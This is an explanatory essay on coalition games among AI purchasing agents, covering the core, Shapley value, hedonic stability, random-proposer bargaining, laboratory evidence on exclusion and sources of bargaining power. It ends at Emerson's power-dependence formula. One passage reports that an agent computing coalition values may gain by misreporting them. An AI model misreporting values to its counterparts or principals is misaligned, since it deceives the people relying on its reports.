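# Coalitions, exclusion and bargaining power among AI agents

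## Coalition games and what they leave open

A coalition game is a mathematical model of players who can gain by making agreements in groups. It lists every group that could form and the payoff each group could secure. Game theorists use it to study how the members might share that payoff and whether their agreement would last. Most accounts date game theory to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists have since used coalition games to study cartels, customs unions and political parties. Computer scientists apply them to software agents, and *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (Payne and Riley, 2026) lists bulk buying among the possible applications.

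### Three buyers and one discount

Suppose three purchasing agents, A, B and C, each buy for a different company. An agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal, and these three are language models that send messages and make offers. The company each agent buys for is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A supplier will give a discount worth 1 (in, say, tens of thousands of euros) to any two buyers that order together. The discount stays the same if the third buyer joins, and a buyer that orders alone pays the full price.

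A coalition is a group of players who act together under an agreement. Three agents can form seven coalitions, as Payne and Riley count them: three singles, three pairs and the grand coalition, which contains every player. There are five ways to sort the three agents into separate groups. The coalition value $v(S)$ is the total payoff that the members of coalition $S$ can secure together, so the supplier's offer amounts to this:

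$$v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{C\}) = 0$$
$$v(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A,C\}) = v(\{B,C\}) = 1$$
$$v(\{A,B,C\}) = 1$$

Game theorists call it the symmetric three-player majority game because it has the same structure as a committee of three that needs two votes to pass a motion. The payoff is transferable because the discount is money, which the members of a coalition can split however they like. A player's outside option is what it gets if it walks away from the deal on offer, and a fallback payoff is the fixed form of this. Each buyer's fallback is 0, but its outside option can be much higher, since a buyer that walks away from A may still be able to partner with C.

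Suppose that A and B order together and take half each, leaving C with nothing. This is a case of exclusion, which means leaving a player out of an agreement, or making an agreement at its expense, when another agreement could have included it and left everyone better off than with no deal. Here, all three could have ordered together and taken a third each. A and B would each get a sixth less that way than in the deal they made, because the total stays at 1 whether two or three buyers share it.

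*Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) describes a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while dealing noncooperatively with everyone else. A coalition differs from a team, whose members share one goal. If A, B and C all bought for the same company, they would be a team, and it would hardly matter whose budget the discount went to. Coalition members cooperate while the agreement lasts, but each still answers to its own principal.

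Collusion is coordination, often hidden, that harms people outside the group or breaks the rules the group is meant to follow. The joint order by A and B is not collusion, because the supplier invited it and C pays what it would have paid anyway. It would have been collusion if the supplier had asked for independent bids and A and B had secretly agreed on theirs. A cartel is both a coalition and a case of collusion, because its members bargain over how to split the profits while their customers pay the monopoly price.

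### What the standard model assumes

In the standard model, agreements are binding, so if A promises B half of the discount, A pays it. Ray and Vohra deliberately set enforcement aside in this way to concentrate on how groups form.

These games also assume complete information: every player knows what every coalition is worth. That assumption is questionable for software agents, because someone has to compute the values. Payne and Riley point out that an agent asked to value a coalition it will never join has no incentive to value it correctly, and may gain by misreporting the value. Their algorithm assigns each agent only coalitions to which it belongs, though an agent could still misreport the value of one of those.

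The remaining assumption is that nothing the players outside a coalition $S$ do can prevent $S$ from achieving its payoffs (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). Partition function games drop this assumption and let a coalition's value depend on how the other players have grouped themselves.

The difference can make being outside a coalition an advantage instead of a disadvantage. In Ray and Vohra's formula for a market of identical firms that each choose how much to sell, a seller's profit is proportional to $1/(m+1)^2$, where $m$ is the number of separate sellers and a cartel counts as one seller. Scale the profits so that the constant is 144. Three separate firms then earn 9 each. If two of them form a cartel, it earns 16, or 8 per member, and the firm outside also earns 16. A cartel of all three earns 36, or 12 per member. A firm therefore does best when it is outside a cartel of the other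 two. In the discount game that is the worst position, and the standard model fits that game well enough as long as C's purchases don't affect the price that A and B pay.

### The core and the Shapley value

Game theorists have proposed many solution concepts for how the players should divide what they can get. The core and the Shapley value are the best known.

The core is the set of payoff divisions that no coalition could improve on by acting alone. Write $N$ for the set of all players and $x_i$ for the payoff of player $i$. With transferable payoffs, a division is in the core if it hands out exactly what the grand coalition can secure, and if every coalition receives at least its own value:

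$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S$$

A coalition that could do better on its own "blocks" the division. In the discount game some pair blocks every division, and the proof takes three lines:

$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \quad x_A + x_C \ge 1, \quad x_B + x_C \ge 1$$
$$\text{Adding these up: } 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) \ge 3, \ \text{ so } \ x_A + x_B + x_C \ge 1.5$$
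$$\text{But } x_A + x_B + x_C = v(N) = 1$$

The core is empty. In a negotiation, this would look like an endless series of better offers. Suppose A and B are about to settle on half each. Before they sign, C offers A 0.6 and keeps 0.4, so both gain. B would now get nothing, so B offers C an even split, which C prefers to 0.4. A is then left with nothing and has reason to make B a new offer. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability, because whatever the players are about to agree, some of them can do better with a different deal. The process stops only when players sign a binding agreement, and the algebra doesn't show when that will happen.

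In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley separately proved that a game with transferable payoffs has a non-empty core exactly when the grand coalition can produce at least as much as any scheme in which the players divide their time among coalitions. Suppose each buyer divides its time equally between its two possible partners. Each pair then exists half of the time, and the three pairs together produce $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$. The grand coalition can produce only 1, so the core is empty. If the supplier raised the discount for a three-way order to 1.5, the core would contain one division, half for each buyer, and no pair would gain by dropping the third. The instability therefore comes from how little the third buyer adds, and more agreeable negotiators would not remove it.

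The Shapley value takes a different route. It is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could join:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S:\, i \in S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(|N|-|S|)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which the members of $S$, and no one else, arrive before $i$. If the three buyers arrive one at a time, the first adds nothing, because one buyer gets no discount. The second adds 1, and the third adds nothing, because the other two already have the discount. Each buyer comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of $2/6 = 1/3$.

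Shapley derived the formula from four requirements: the players share out the whole of $v(N)$, interchangeable players get the same payoff, a player that never adds anything gets nothing, and each player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of its payoffs in each. His formula is the only one that meets all four. Serrano therefore presents the Shapley value as an answer to what players ought to get, and the core as an answer to what one should expect to happen. (Applied to voting bodies, the same averaging gives a power index.) In the discount game, the Shapley value gives each player 1/3, which is outside the core because any pair would receive 2/3 in total when it could get 1 on its own.

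Under some bargaining rules, selfish players do end up with their Shapley values. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing while the rest continue bargaining. If players' behaviour does not depend on the history of the talks, their expected payoffs are their Shapley values. But these rules let any buyer still in the talks veto a deal between the other two, and C has no such veto under the supplier's offer, which is open to any pair.

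Neither result shows which pair will form. The core is empty whichever pair forms, and the Shapley value is the same for all three buyers. A value of 1/3 does not mean that all three will get something, because it can be an average over deals that each leave one buyer with nothing. Suppose that each pair is equally likely to form and splits the discount evenly. A given buyer is then in the deal two times out of three and gets 1/2 of the discount when included, which averages to 1/3.

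The gap exists partly because cooperative game theory mostly takes it as given that a coalition has formed, as Serrano says. He himself concentrates on the case where the grand coalition forms. Sless, Hazon, Kraus and colleagues (2018) add that such a model assigns a value to every possible coalition but doesn't capture the possibility that some may not form. For example, two buyers whose systems cannot exchange messages still have a $v(S)$ of 1 in the model.

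### When players can choose only their company

Sometimes the shares are fixed in advance. Suppose the supplier splits the discount equally among the companies on an order, and the companies forbid side payments. Their agents can then negotiate only over whom to order with. Theorists model this as a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who is in its own group. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), which gave each player a utility that depends on its coalition as well as on what it consumes. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) later gave the modern form of the stability tests for moves by a single player.

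The outcome of a hedonic game is a partition $\pi$, which puts every player in exactly one group. Write $\pi(i)$ for the group of player $i$, and $S \succ_i T$ when $i$ strictly prefers group $S$ to group $T$. Three tests of stability are in common use:

- A partition is *Nash stable* if no player would rather be in another existing group, or alone: there is no player $i$ and no other group $C$ in $\pi$ (or empty $C$) with $C \cup \{i\} \succ_i \pi(i)$.
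- It is *individually stable* if every such move that a player would like to make would leave some member $j$ of the receiving group worse off: $C \succ_j C \cup \{i\}$.
- It is *core stable* if no set of players would all rather form a group of their own: there is no $S$ with $S \succ_i \pi(i)$ for every $i$ in $S$.

The tests differ in who has to consent. *On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) describes *Nash stability* as protection against a player who can join or leave a group without permission. Under individual stability, each member of the group being joined can veto the move. Nash stability implies individual stability because it rules out profitable moves whether or not the receiving group would accept them, as Aziz and Brandl (2012) set out in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*. *Testing Stability Properties in Graphical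 Hedonic Games* (2018) also defines a weaker test, in which the group that the player leaves has a veto too. The core test applies the idea of blocking from above to groupings instead of divisions of money.

With equal shares, a buyer in the discount game gets 0 alone, 1/2 in a pair and 1/3 in a group of three. The tests then come out as follows.

| Arrangement | Nash stable | Individually stable | Core stable |
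|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | yes | yes | no |
| A pair, and one buyer alone | no | yes | yes |
| Everyone alone | no | no | no |

In the middle row, A and B are together and C is alone. C would like to join them and get 1/3, but A and B would each fall from 1/2 to 1/3, so they will refuse if they can. C also can't persuade A to leave B, because A gets 1/2 in either pair. So the arrangement is stable, and C gets nothing. If anyone may join an order without permission, C joins, and the group of three is Nash stable because a buyer who leaves it alone drops to 0. It fails the core test, however, because two buyers who left together would each gain. Whether C gets 1/3 or nothing therefore depends on the access rule, even though the discount is the same.

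In the version where the buyers can divide the money freely, C can respond to being excluded by offering A 0.6 and keeping 0.4, so the exclusion is unstable. With fixed shares, C can't make that offer, and the exclusion becomes stable.

A core-stable outcome can also exclude a player when this benefits nobody. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, gives a three-player game in which each player gets 0 alone and 1 in a group of two or three. If two players pair up and leave the third alone, the outcome is core stable, because every member of a blocking group must strictly gain and the pair would gain nothing by admitting the third. Individual stability rules out this outcome, because the third player would gain by joining and the pair would lose nothing.

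In another of Suksompong's examples, it is clear from the start that player 3 will be alone. All three players rank the possible groups in the same order, from best to worst: 1 and 2 together, 1 alone, 2 alone, all three together, 1 and 3 together, 2 and 3 together, and 3 alone. Player 3 would therefore rather be in any group than alone, while players 1 and 2 would each rather be alone than in a group with player 3. No partition is Nash stable, because player 3 joins somebody whenever it is alone, and whoever it joins has a reason to leave. The partition with players 1 and 2 together and player 3 alone is core stable.

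For games with a common ranking like this one, Suksompong proves that a partition that is both core stable and individually stable always exists. The procedure for finding it picks the highest-ranked group, taking the largest if several tie, sets its members aside, and repeats with whoever remains. In the discount game with equal shares, three pairs tie at the first step. Any of them can be picked, and that choice determines which buyer ends up alone. With general preferences, finding a stable partition is harder. Twenty agents can form 1,048,575 coalitions, and *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) credits Coralio Ballester with the proof that detecting stable partitions is NP-complete under all three tests, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

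Breaking the tie requires knowing who moves when. Ray and Vohra observe that the classical theory of blocking leaves out what happens after a coalition blocks. Their own framework adds a protocol, a rule that determines who may act at each date. A protocol might pick the proposer at random each time, or let the first player to reject an offer make the next one. Once there is a protocol, which two buyers get the discount depends on who may speak first and whom that agent approaches.

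## When leaving a player out pays

In the discount game a third buyer adds nothing to an order, so A and B lose nothing by going ahead without C. Suppose the supplier now gives a slightly larger discount when all three order together: 1 for three buyers, 0.9 for any two, and still nothing for a buyer on its own. The three can now share more money than any pair can. A and B may leave C out all the same, because C could use its place in a three-way deal to hold out for more than the 0.1 that it adds. (Nobody is paying them to shut C out, as a supplier might through an exclusive contract.)

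### Random proposers

Whether C loses its place depends on the rules of the talks. The most common set of rules goes back to *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), in which David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled legislators who divide a fixed sum by majority vote. Okada (1996), in *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*, applied similar rules to games in which coalitions differ in value. A round has four steps:

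1. A lottery picks the proposer, and each player has the same chance.
2. The proposer names a coalition that includes itself, and a division of what that coalition can earn.
3. The other members of the named coalition accept or reject, one after another. Anyone outside it has no vote.
4. If every member accepts, the game ends and the outsiders get nothing. If one of them refuses, the next round begins with a new lottery.

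Rejecting a proposal delays any agreement. A payoff of 1 that arrives a round later is worth only $\delta$ now, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. One can also interpret $\delta$ as the probability that the talks continue for another round, as in Okada's *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*.

Theorists usually look for a stationary equilibrium, in which no player's behaviour depends on earlier rounds and none could gain by changing its own strategy. In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, Evdokimov (2026) points out that payoffs need not be unique when behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, even under simple majority rule. According to a theorem that Evdokimov credits to Yan, all stationary equilibria of a symmetric game like this one give the same expected payoffs, provided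 that all players are equally patient and equally likely to propose.

### The price of a partner

Let $a$ be the value of a pair, and let $V$ be what each player expects to get before the lottery. A responder who refuses an offer can expect $V$ one round later, which is worth $\delta V$ now. It therefore accepts any offer of at least $\delta V$, and a selfish proposer offers exactly that much. So $\delta V$ is the price of a partner. A proposer who buys one partner keeps $a - \delta V$, and a proposer who buys both keeps $1 - 2\delta V$. The pair is the better deal for the proposer when

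$$a - \delta V > 1 - 2\delta V, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta V > 1 - a$$

The right-hand side, $1 - a$, is the value the third player adds. A proposer leaves that player out when the share it would need to join is larger than the value it adds.

Now suppose that only pairs form. Every deal then produces $a$, and by symmetry each player expects $V = a/3$. Putting this into the condition gives

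$$\frac{\delta a}{3} > 1 - a, \quad \text{or} \quad a > \frac{3}{3+\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ the threshold is about 0.77, so a pair worth 0.9 is well above it. Each buyer expects 0.3 before the lottery, and the price of a partner is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. If A wins the lottery and approaches B, its two options look like this:

| A's proposal | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order with B only | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.90 |
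| Order with both | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

A gains 0.17 by leaving C out, and the group loses 0.1. Before the lottery, all three buyers would have been better off with a rule that allowed only three-way orders, since each would then have expected 1/3 instead of 0.3. But whoever wins the lottery would rather not have that rule.

C can't secure a place by asking for less, because the rules give it no way to commit in advance to accepting a low offer. Okada examines this problem with the same values and players who are almost perfectly patient. The proposer keeps 0.6, its partner gets 0.3 and the third player gets nothing. All three would prefer a division of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, but the third player would refuse it if the proposer offered it. Although 0.04 is better than being left out, a third player who has been included can reject the offer and force another round of bargaining, which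 is worth 0.3 to it.

Baron and Ferejohn's majority rule is the case $a = 1$, as in the original discount game. The proposer then gains nothing by buying a third vote. With $\delta = 0.9$, the proposer keeps 0.7, buys one vote for 0.3 and gives the other player nothing. Exclusion here changes who gets the money but doesn't reduce the total. *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada, 2012) treats this as the extreme case of a wider class in which the grand coalition never forms.

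### When everyone is included

The same comparison gives the opposite case. If every proposer includes everyone, each player expects $V = 1/3$ and the price of a partner is $\delta/3$. No proposer gains by switching to a pair as long as that price is no higher than what the third player adds:

$$\frac{\delta}{3} \le 1 - a, \quad \text{or} \quad a \le 1 - \frac{\delta}{3}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, this holds for pairs worth up to 0.7. That leaves a gap between 0.7 and 0.77 in which neither pattern is an equilibrium. If proposers always included everyone, a partner would cost more than it added, and a proposer would do better with a pair. If they formed only pairs, partners would be cheap enough for a proposer to want both. In equilibrium they mix the two, and the price of a partner is exactly what a third player adds, $\delta V = 1 - a$. Let $q$ be the probability of a three-way deal. The three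 expected payoffs must add up to what the deals produce on average, so

$$\frac{3(1-a)}{\delta} = q + (1-q)a, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{3}{\delta} - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a pair worth 0.75, $q$ is one third. The proposer gets 0.5 whichever deal it makes, and each partner gets 0.25. Oddly, making pairs more valuable can lower everyone's expected payoff. As $a$ rises from 0.70 to 0.77, each player's expected payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.26, because the loss of three-way deals outweighs the increase in the value of pairs.

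Patience makes exclusion more likely. A player who can afford to wait asks for more, and both thresholds fall as $\delta$ rises. When waiting costs almost nothing they are 2/3 and 3/4. The lower one has a simple meaning: a pair worth less than 2/3 earns less per member than the group of three does. Okada's general condition for $n$ players with equal chances of proposing is that including everyone is an equilibrium when, for every smaller coalition $S$ with $s$ members,

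$$v(N) \ge \frac{v(S)}{1 - \delta\,\frac{n-s}{n}}$$

As $\delta$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches $s/n$, and the condition becomes $v(N)/n \ge v(S)/s$. The grand coalition must have the highest value per member, which is the same as requiring an equal division to be in the core. For three identical players, the core is empty exactly when a pair is worth more than 2/3 of what all three are worth together. So when players are patient, the risk of exclusion begins at the same point where the core becomes empty. The supplier who offered 1.5 for a three-way order and 1 for a pair was exactly on this boundary.

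Changing the rule for choosing the next proposer affects how the deal is split more than who is in it. In a 1993 model by Kalyan Chatterjee and co-authors, the first player to reject an offer makes the next one. This makes refusing more valuable, because it guarantees the next turn. With pairs worth 0.9 and $\delta = 0.9$, the proposer keeps about 0.47 and its partner gets 0.43, while the third player still gets nothing. Okada reports that the condition on value per member holds in this model too. Kawamori's *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers* (2006) treats the two rules as opposite extremes of one model, in which a player's chance of proposing next depends on who rejected the last offer.

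### Reopening the deal

So far the game has ended with the first agreement. In practice, A and B could sign their deal and then go back to C, since there is still 0.1 to gain. Okada extended the model to let the players renegotiate, with the current agreement as their fallback. Repeated renegotiation always leads to the largest total. The usual economic argument, that people who can bargain freely won't pass up gains they could share, therefore holds under these rules.

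C gets little from it, though. Once A and B have secured 0.9, the three bargain over the remaining 0.1, and C can expect about 0.03 if each is equally likely to propose. Renegotiation can even hurt C in games where nobody would have left it out. Suppose a pair is worth only 0.6. Without renegotiation, all three agree at once and C can expect a third. If A and B sign first and approach C afterwards, the three bargain over the remaining 0.4, and C can expect about 0.13. Okada finds that players who foresee renegotiation have a reason to form a smaller coalition first for this kind of gain, even though the final agreement includes everyone.

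### Exclusion in the laboratory

The theory assumes selfish players who can calculate what they would get by refusing an offer. *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, 1999) reports an experiment with people in a game with no second round. A proposer chose one or two partners and offered a division, and a refusal left everyone with nothing. Depending on the version of the game, a pair earned between 6.7 and 30 percent less than the group of three, and the player left out always got zero.

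A huge majority of proposers in this game chose a pair, though selfish players would leave nobody out. There is no second round, so a player who refuses gets nothing. Selfish partners would therefore accept almost nothing, and the proposer could include both and keep almost the whole sum. Choosing pairs wasted between 5 and 20 percent of the money and excluded between one sixth and almost one third of the participants. Because a pair leaves out one player in three, between half and nearly all of the groups excluded someone.

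Okada and Riedl trace this to responders who punish unfair offers and proposers who expect them to. In the model, a sense of fairness determines how much a proposer must offer a partner, even when patience doesn't. Suppose that every responder refuses anything below 0.25. If a pair is worth 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.65 with one partner and 0.5 with two, so it leaves someone out. If a pair is worth 0.7, it keeps 0.45 with one partner and 0.5 with two, so it includes everyone. This fits the published version, Okada and Riedl (2005), in which people chose inefficient pairs in a large majority of cases when the pairs were relatively valuable. The demand for a fair share protects the responder who gets an offer, but when pairs are valuable it also gives the proposer a reason to exclude the other responder.

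Leaving a player out can pay because responders mostly accept deals that leave someone else with nothing. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, note that the included responders in Okada and Riedl's experiment did not punish proposers for leaving out the third player. In their own experiment, a proposer divided 3,000 points among three people, and either responder could reduce the proposer's payoff to zero by refusing. They asked each responder how they would answer every possible offer. Half of the responders looked only at their own share. The other half also considered the other responder's share, but some refused offers that gave that person too little and others refused offers that gave that person too much.

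The two experiments had different results on how well existing models of fairness explain such choices. Okada and Riedl found that some models matched the overall pattern surprisingly well. Riedl and Výrašteková found only one responder whose whole strategy fitted a model of inequality aversion, the dislike of unequal payoffs. Their test is stricter, because a model can predict the averages correctly and still be wrong about nearly every individual.

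The experiment closest to the worked example is in *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), which allowed counter-offers. A randomly chosen proposer could share 300 points among three players or 260 between two, so a pair was worth 0.87 of the three-player total. If the proposal was refused, one of the other two players became the proposer. Twelve sets of nine participants each played 20 rounds in changing groups of three. Six of the sets played a version that added 100 points to everyone's payoff regardless of the outcome. Pairs formed in over 86 percent of the 720 outcomes.

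That is close to what the theory predicts, since a pair worth 0.87 is above the threshold for patient players. The splits were further from the prediction. Under this rule, a responder who refuses has a 50% chance of proposing next. If proposers picked partners at random and delay did not reduce payoffs, selfish players would split the 260 points 156 to 104. The most common split was 130 each, and it became more common as people gained experience.

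Equal sharing inside a coalition did not help the person outside it. A proposer who expects to share equally gets 130 in a pair (half of 260) but only 100 in the full group (a third of 300). This is the same comparison of value per member as before, but it now results from a fairness norm instead of patience. *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015) found the same preference under much looser rules. Groups of three bargained in real time over how to divide regular payments, which they received only while a majority agreed on the division. The most common agreement was again an equal split between two people.

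Funaki and colleagues found some concern for the outsider. In the first round of the basic version, groups of three were more common than pairs, but by the second round pairs were more common. The extra 100 points should have made no difference to selfish players, yet the share of pairs rose from 78 to 95 percent. The researchers suggest that participants felt less guilty about leaving someone out when that person still got something.

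People also refused three-way offers more often than offers to a pair, partly because a three-way offer has two people who can refuse it. In the basic version, responders refused 22 percent of first offers to a pair. If two responders each refused at that rate, 39 percent of three-way offers would fail, and 38 percent did. In the version with the bonus, the same calculation gives 31 percent, but 65 percent of three-way offers failed, so participants in that version were more reluctant to accept a three-way offer than an offer to a pair.

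### The weakest pair

In those games the core was empty. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, compared games with and without a core and dropped the fixed order of moves. Any of the three participants could make an offer at any time, and a deal needed the consent of everyone in it. In one treatment they could also talk in a chat window that all three could see. One of the games had these values:

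$$v(ABC) = 120, \quad v(AB) = 90, \quad v(AC) = 70, \quad v(BC) = 50$$

This game has a core, which contains, for example, 65 for A, 30 for B and 25 for C. An equal division of 40 each is not in the core, because A and B could get 45 each as a pair. In Okada's 2012 classification, when one player adds less to the group than an equal third, that player gets what it adds and the other two share the rest. C adds 30, which is less than 40, so patient players bargaining under random proposers would almost always include everyone, with 45 each for A and B and 30 for C.

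Shinoda and Funaki found that agreements among all three players were much more likely when the game had a core. In those games, the agreed divisions were often in the core. Most of the others passed a weaker test, the equal division core, which a division fails only if some group could make all of its members better off by leaving and sharing equally.

The outcomes that failed even this test did so because people overlooked the pair with the lowest value, B and C. Suppose that A gets 80 and the other two get 20 each. A has no reason to leave with either of them, but B and C could leave together and take 25 each. If neither of them thinks of it, A, the player with the best alternatives, keeps money it would have had to share if they had threatened to leave.

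### When the game is hard to see through

The share a responder can demand depends on what would happen if it refused, which both it and the proposer have to work out. A responder that thinks only of the current round asks for very little, so the proposer gives up little by including it. A responder that overrates its prospects asks for too much and may be replaced by one that asks for less. The proposer's choice therefore depends on what each responder actually asks for, whether the responder is a student or a language model.

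Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, give an example of how hard the calculation can be. Alice, Bob and Carol divide one dollar by majority vote. Alice makes the first proposal, Bob the second and Carol the third, and if all three fail, each gets a default payoff. Suppose the defaults are 0.2 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.4 for Carol. Carol looks strong, because she has the highest default and the last word. Working backwards gives a different answer:

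- In the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 0.2, keep 0.8 and leave Bob with nothing.
- In the second round, Bob can therefore also get Alice's vote for 0.2. He would keep 0.8 and leave Carol with nothing.
- In the first round, Carol can expect nothing if Alice's proposal fails. Alice can get her vote for free and keep the whole dollar.

Carol's strength in the last round gives Bob a reason to leave her out of the second. She will therefore accept less than any other partner would in the first round.

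To test whether people see this, the researchers had students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine play games of one, two and three rounds. They analysed only the play of people who already had experience with the rules. The Caltech results follow, and those for three rounds cover only the games with a clearly weak partner.

| Proposals at Caltech | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
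|---|---|---|---|
| Offers that buy one partner and leave the other out | 86% | about the same | 77% |
| Of these, offers to the stronger partner | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| Average share the proposer keeps, with a weak partner | 77% | 69% | just over 50% |
| Equal splits, with a weak partner | 9% | 7% | 62% |

In the shortest game, the students identified the weak partner every time and took most of the money. In the longest game, they mostly offered an even split, although any game of several rounds reduces to a one-round game once players work out the later rounds. At Irvine, where students have lower average scores in mathematics, the shift towards even splits came in shorter games. In two-round games, nearly two thirds of the offers to a single partner went to the stronger one, who looked weak because of a low default payoff.

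A taste for fairness cannot explain this on its own, because it would have made the short games more equal too. At Caltech, fairness affected votes in three-round games, but there was no sign that it did in games of one or two rounds. This suggests that people gave more weight to an offer's fairness when they couldn't tell how strong their position was. Given how people voted, a proposer could do little better than split evenly with one partner.

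The move towards equality was mostly towards equal splits between two players. Even in the three-round games at Caltech, 77 percent of offers left a player out. The rest gave something to all three players, and two thirds of those offers were equal.

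## Where bargaining power comes from

The three buyers in the discount game were interchangeable, so any difference in what they got came from the lottery or from who approached whom. Most negotiators differ in more than luck. Bargaining power is a player's ability to obtain a larger share of the gains from agreement, and it has four sources that are easy to confuse. In each of these versions of the discount game, C has one of them and lacks the other three:

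- *An outside option.* C has a standing offer from another supplier, worth 0.4, so it never gets less than that. But A and B can still order without C, and C is now a more expensive partner than either of them because it refuses any offer below 0.4.
- *Being needed.* The supplier gives the discount only if all three order. C can stop the deal by refusing, but it has nowhere else to go and would get nothing either.
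- *Control of procedure.* C is the agenda setter, the player who decides which proposal the others consider, and the talks end after one proposal, so C can keep nearly the whole discount if its partner is selfish.
- *Negotiating skill.* C is better than the others at judging how little a partner will accept. Where A or B would offer half, C offers 0.4 and keeps 0.6.

A player's bargaining power depends on its outside option, which sets the least it has to accept, and on how much the others would lose without it. The difference between these is easiest to see in a three-player game where one player is harder to replace than the others.

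### A vote with weights 50, 49 and 1

Suppose that A can make a deal with B or with C, but B and C can't make one without A:

$$v(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A,C\}) = v(\{A,B,C\}) = 1, \quad \text{and } v(S) = 0 \text{ for every other } S$$

The only change from the original discount game is that B and C are now worth 0 as a pair instead of 1. A committee has these values if A has 50 votes, B has 49, C has 1, and a motion needs 51. A wins with either partner, while B and C together are one vote short.

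*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, 1954) applied the Shapley value to voting bodies. Voters join a coalition one at a time, and the pivotal voter is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
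|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its index is 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote because A needs only one more vote to win, and B and C cannot win together without A.

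A small change in the weights can greatly change a voter's power. *Voting power* repeats the calculation for weights of 49, 49 and 2, which gives all three voters an index of 1/3. A has only one vote fewer than before, but its power has halved because B and C can now reach 51 without it. A large voter's share of the power can also be much larger than its share of the votes. If one shareholder has 400 of 1,000 shares and 600 other people have one share each, the large shareholder is pivotal in 400 of the 601 possible positions, so its index is about 0.67.

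### One seller and two buyers

The same values describe a market in which A has one item to sell. The item is worth nothing to A and 1 to either buyer. In any core division, B can get at most what it adds to the other two:

$$x_B = v(N) - (x_A + x_C) \le v(N) - v(\{A,C\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The same holds for C, so the core contains only one division, in which A takes everything. This happens because the buyers compete. If B is about to pay 0.9, C would rather offer 0.95 than get nothing, and the bidding continues until the price reaches 1. The losing buyer affects the price even though it buys nothing. Without C, any division of the 1 between A and B would be in the core, and the Shapley value would give them half each.

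With both buyers present, the Shapley value gives A only 2/3 because it averages over every order of arrival, including those in which a buyer meets the seller before competition has started. In the order A, B, C, for example, B arrives before C, so B's arrival adds 1. In the core, B's share is limited by what A could get from C, who is always available, so the core describes what is left after the buyers have bid against each other for as long as they can.

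The random-proposer rules from the previous section, with the same discount factor $\delta$, connect the two answers. Let $V_A$ be what A expects before the lottery, and $V_B$ what each buyer expects. If A proposes, it buys one partner for $\delta V_B$. If a buyer proposes, it has to offer A $\delta V_A$. The expected payoffs add up to 1, so $V_B = (1 - V_A)/2$, and

$$V_A = \tfrac13(1 - \delta V_B) + \tfrac23\,\delta V_A, \quad \text{which gives} \quad V_A = \frac{2-\delta}{6-5\delta}$$

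When a delay destroys the whole payoff ($\delta = 0$), A expects 1/3, the same as everyone else, because only the lottery matters. A expects 0.73 with $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.96 with $\delta = 0.99$, and its expected payoff approaches 1 as the loss from delay shrinks to zero. A's position is worth more when it has time to turn from one buyer to the other. The lottery still matters at $\delta = 0.9$, where A gets 0.88 if it wins and 0.66 if a buyer wins.

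Negotiating skill matters little when the core contains only one division. But suppose the item is worth 1 to B and 0.6 to C. C will never pay more than 0.6, so the core contains every price between 0.6 and 1. A's outside option of selling to C guarantees it the first 0.6. The values don't determine how A and B split the remaining 0.4, so a better negotiator or a favourable procedure can affect who gets it.

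### A network with A in the middle

Sociologists study the same game as an exchange network, in which lines connect the people who can trade with each other. Here the lines run from B to A and from A to C. This research goes back to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, who objected to the habit of calling people powerful without asking over whom. He treated power as a property of a relation. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

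$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

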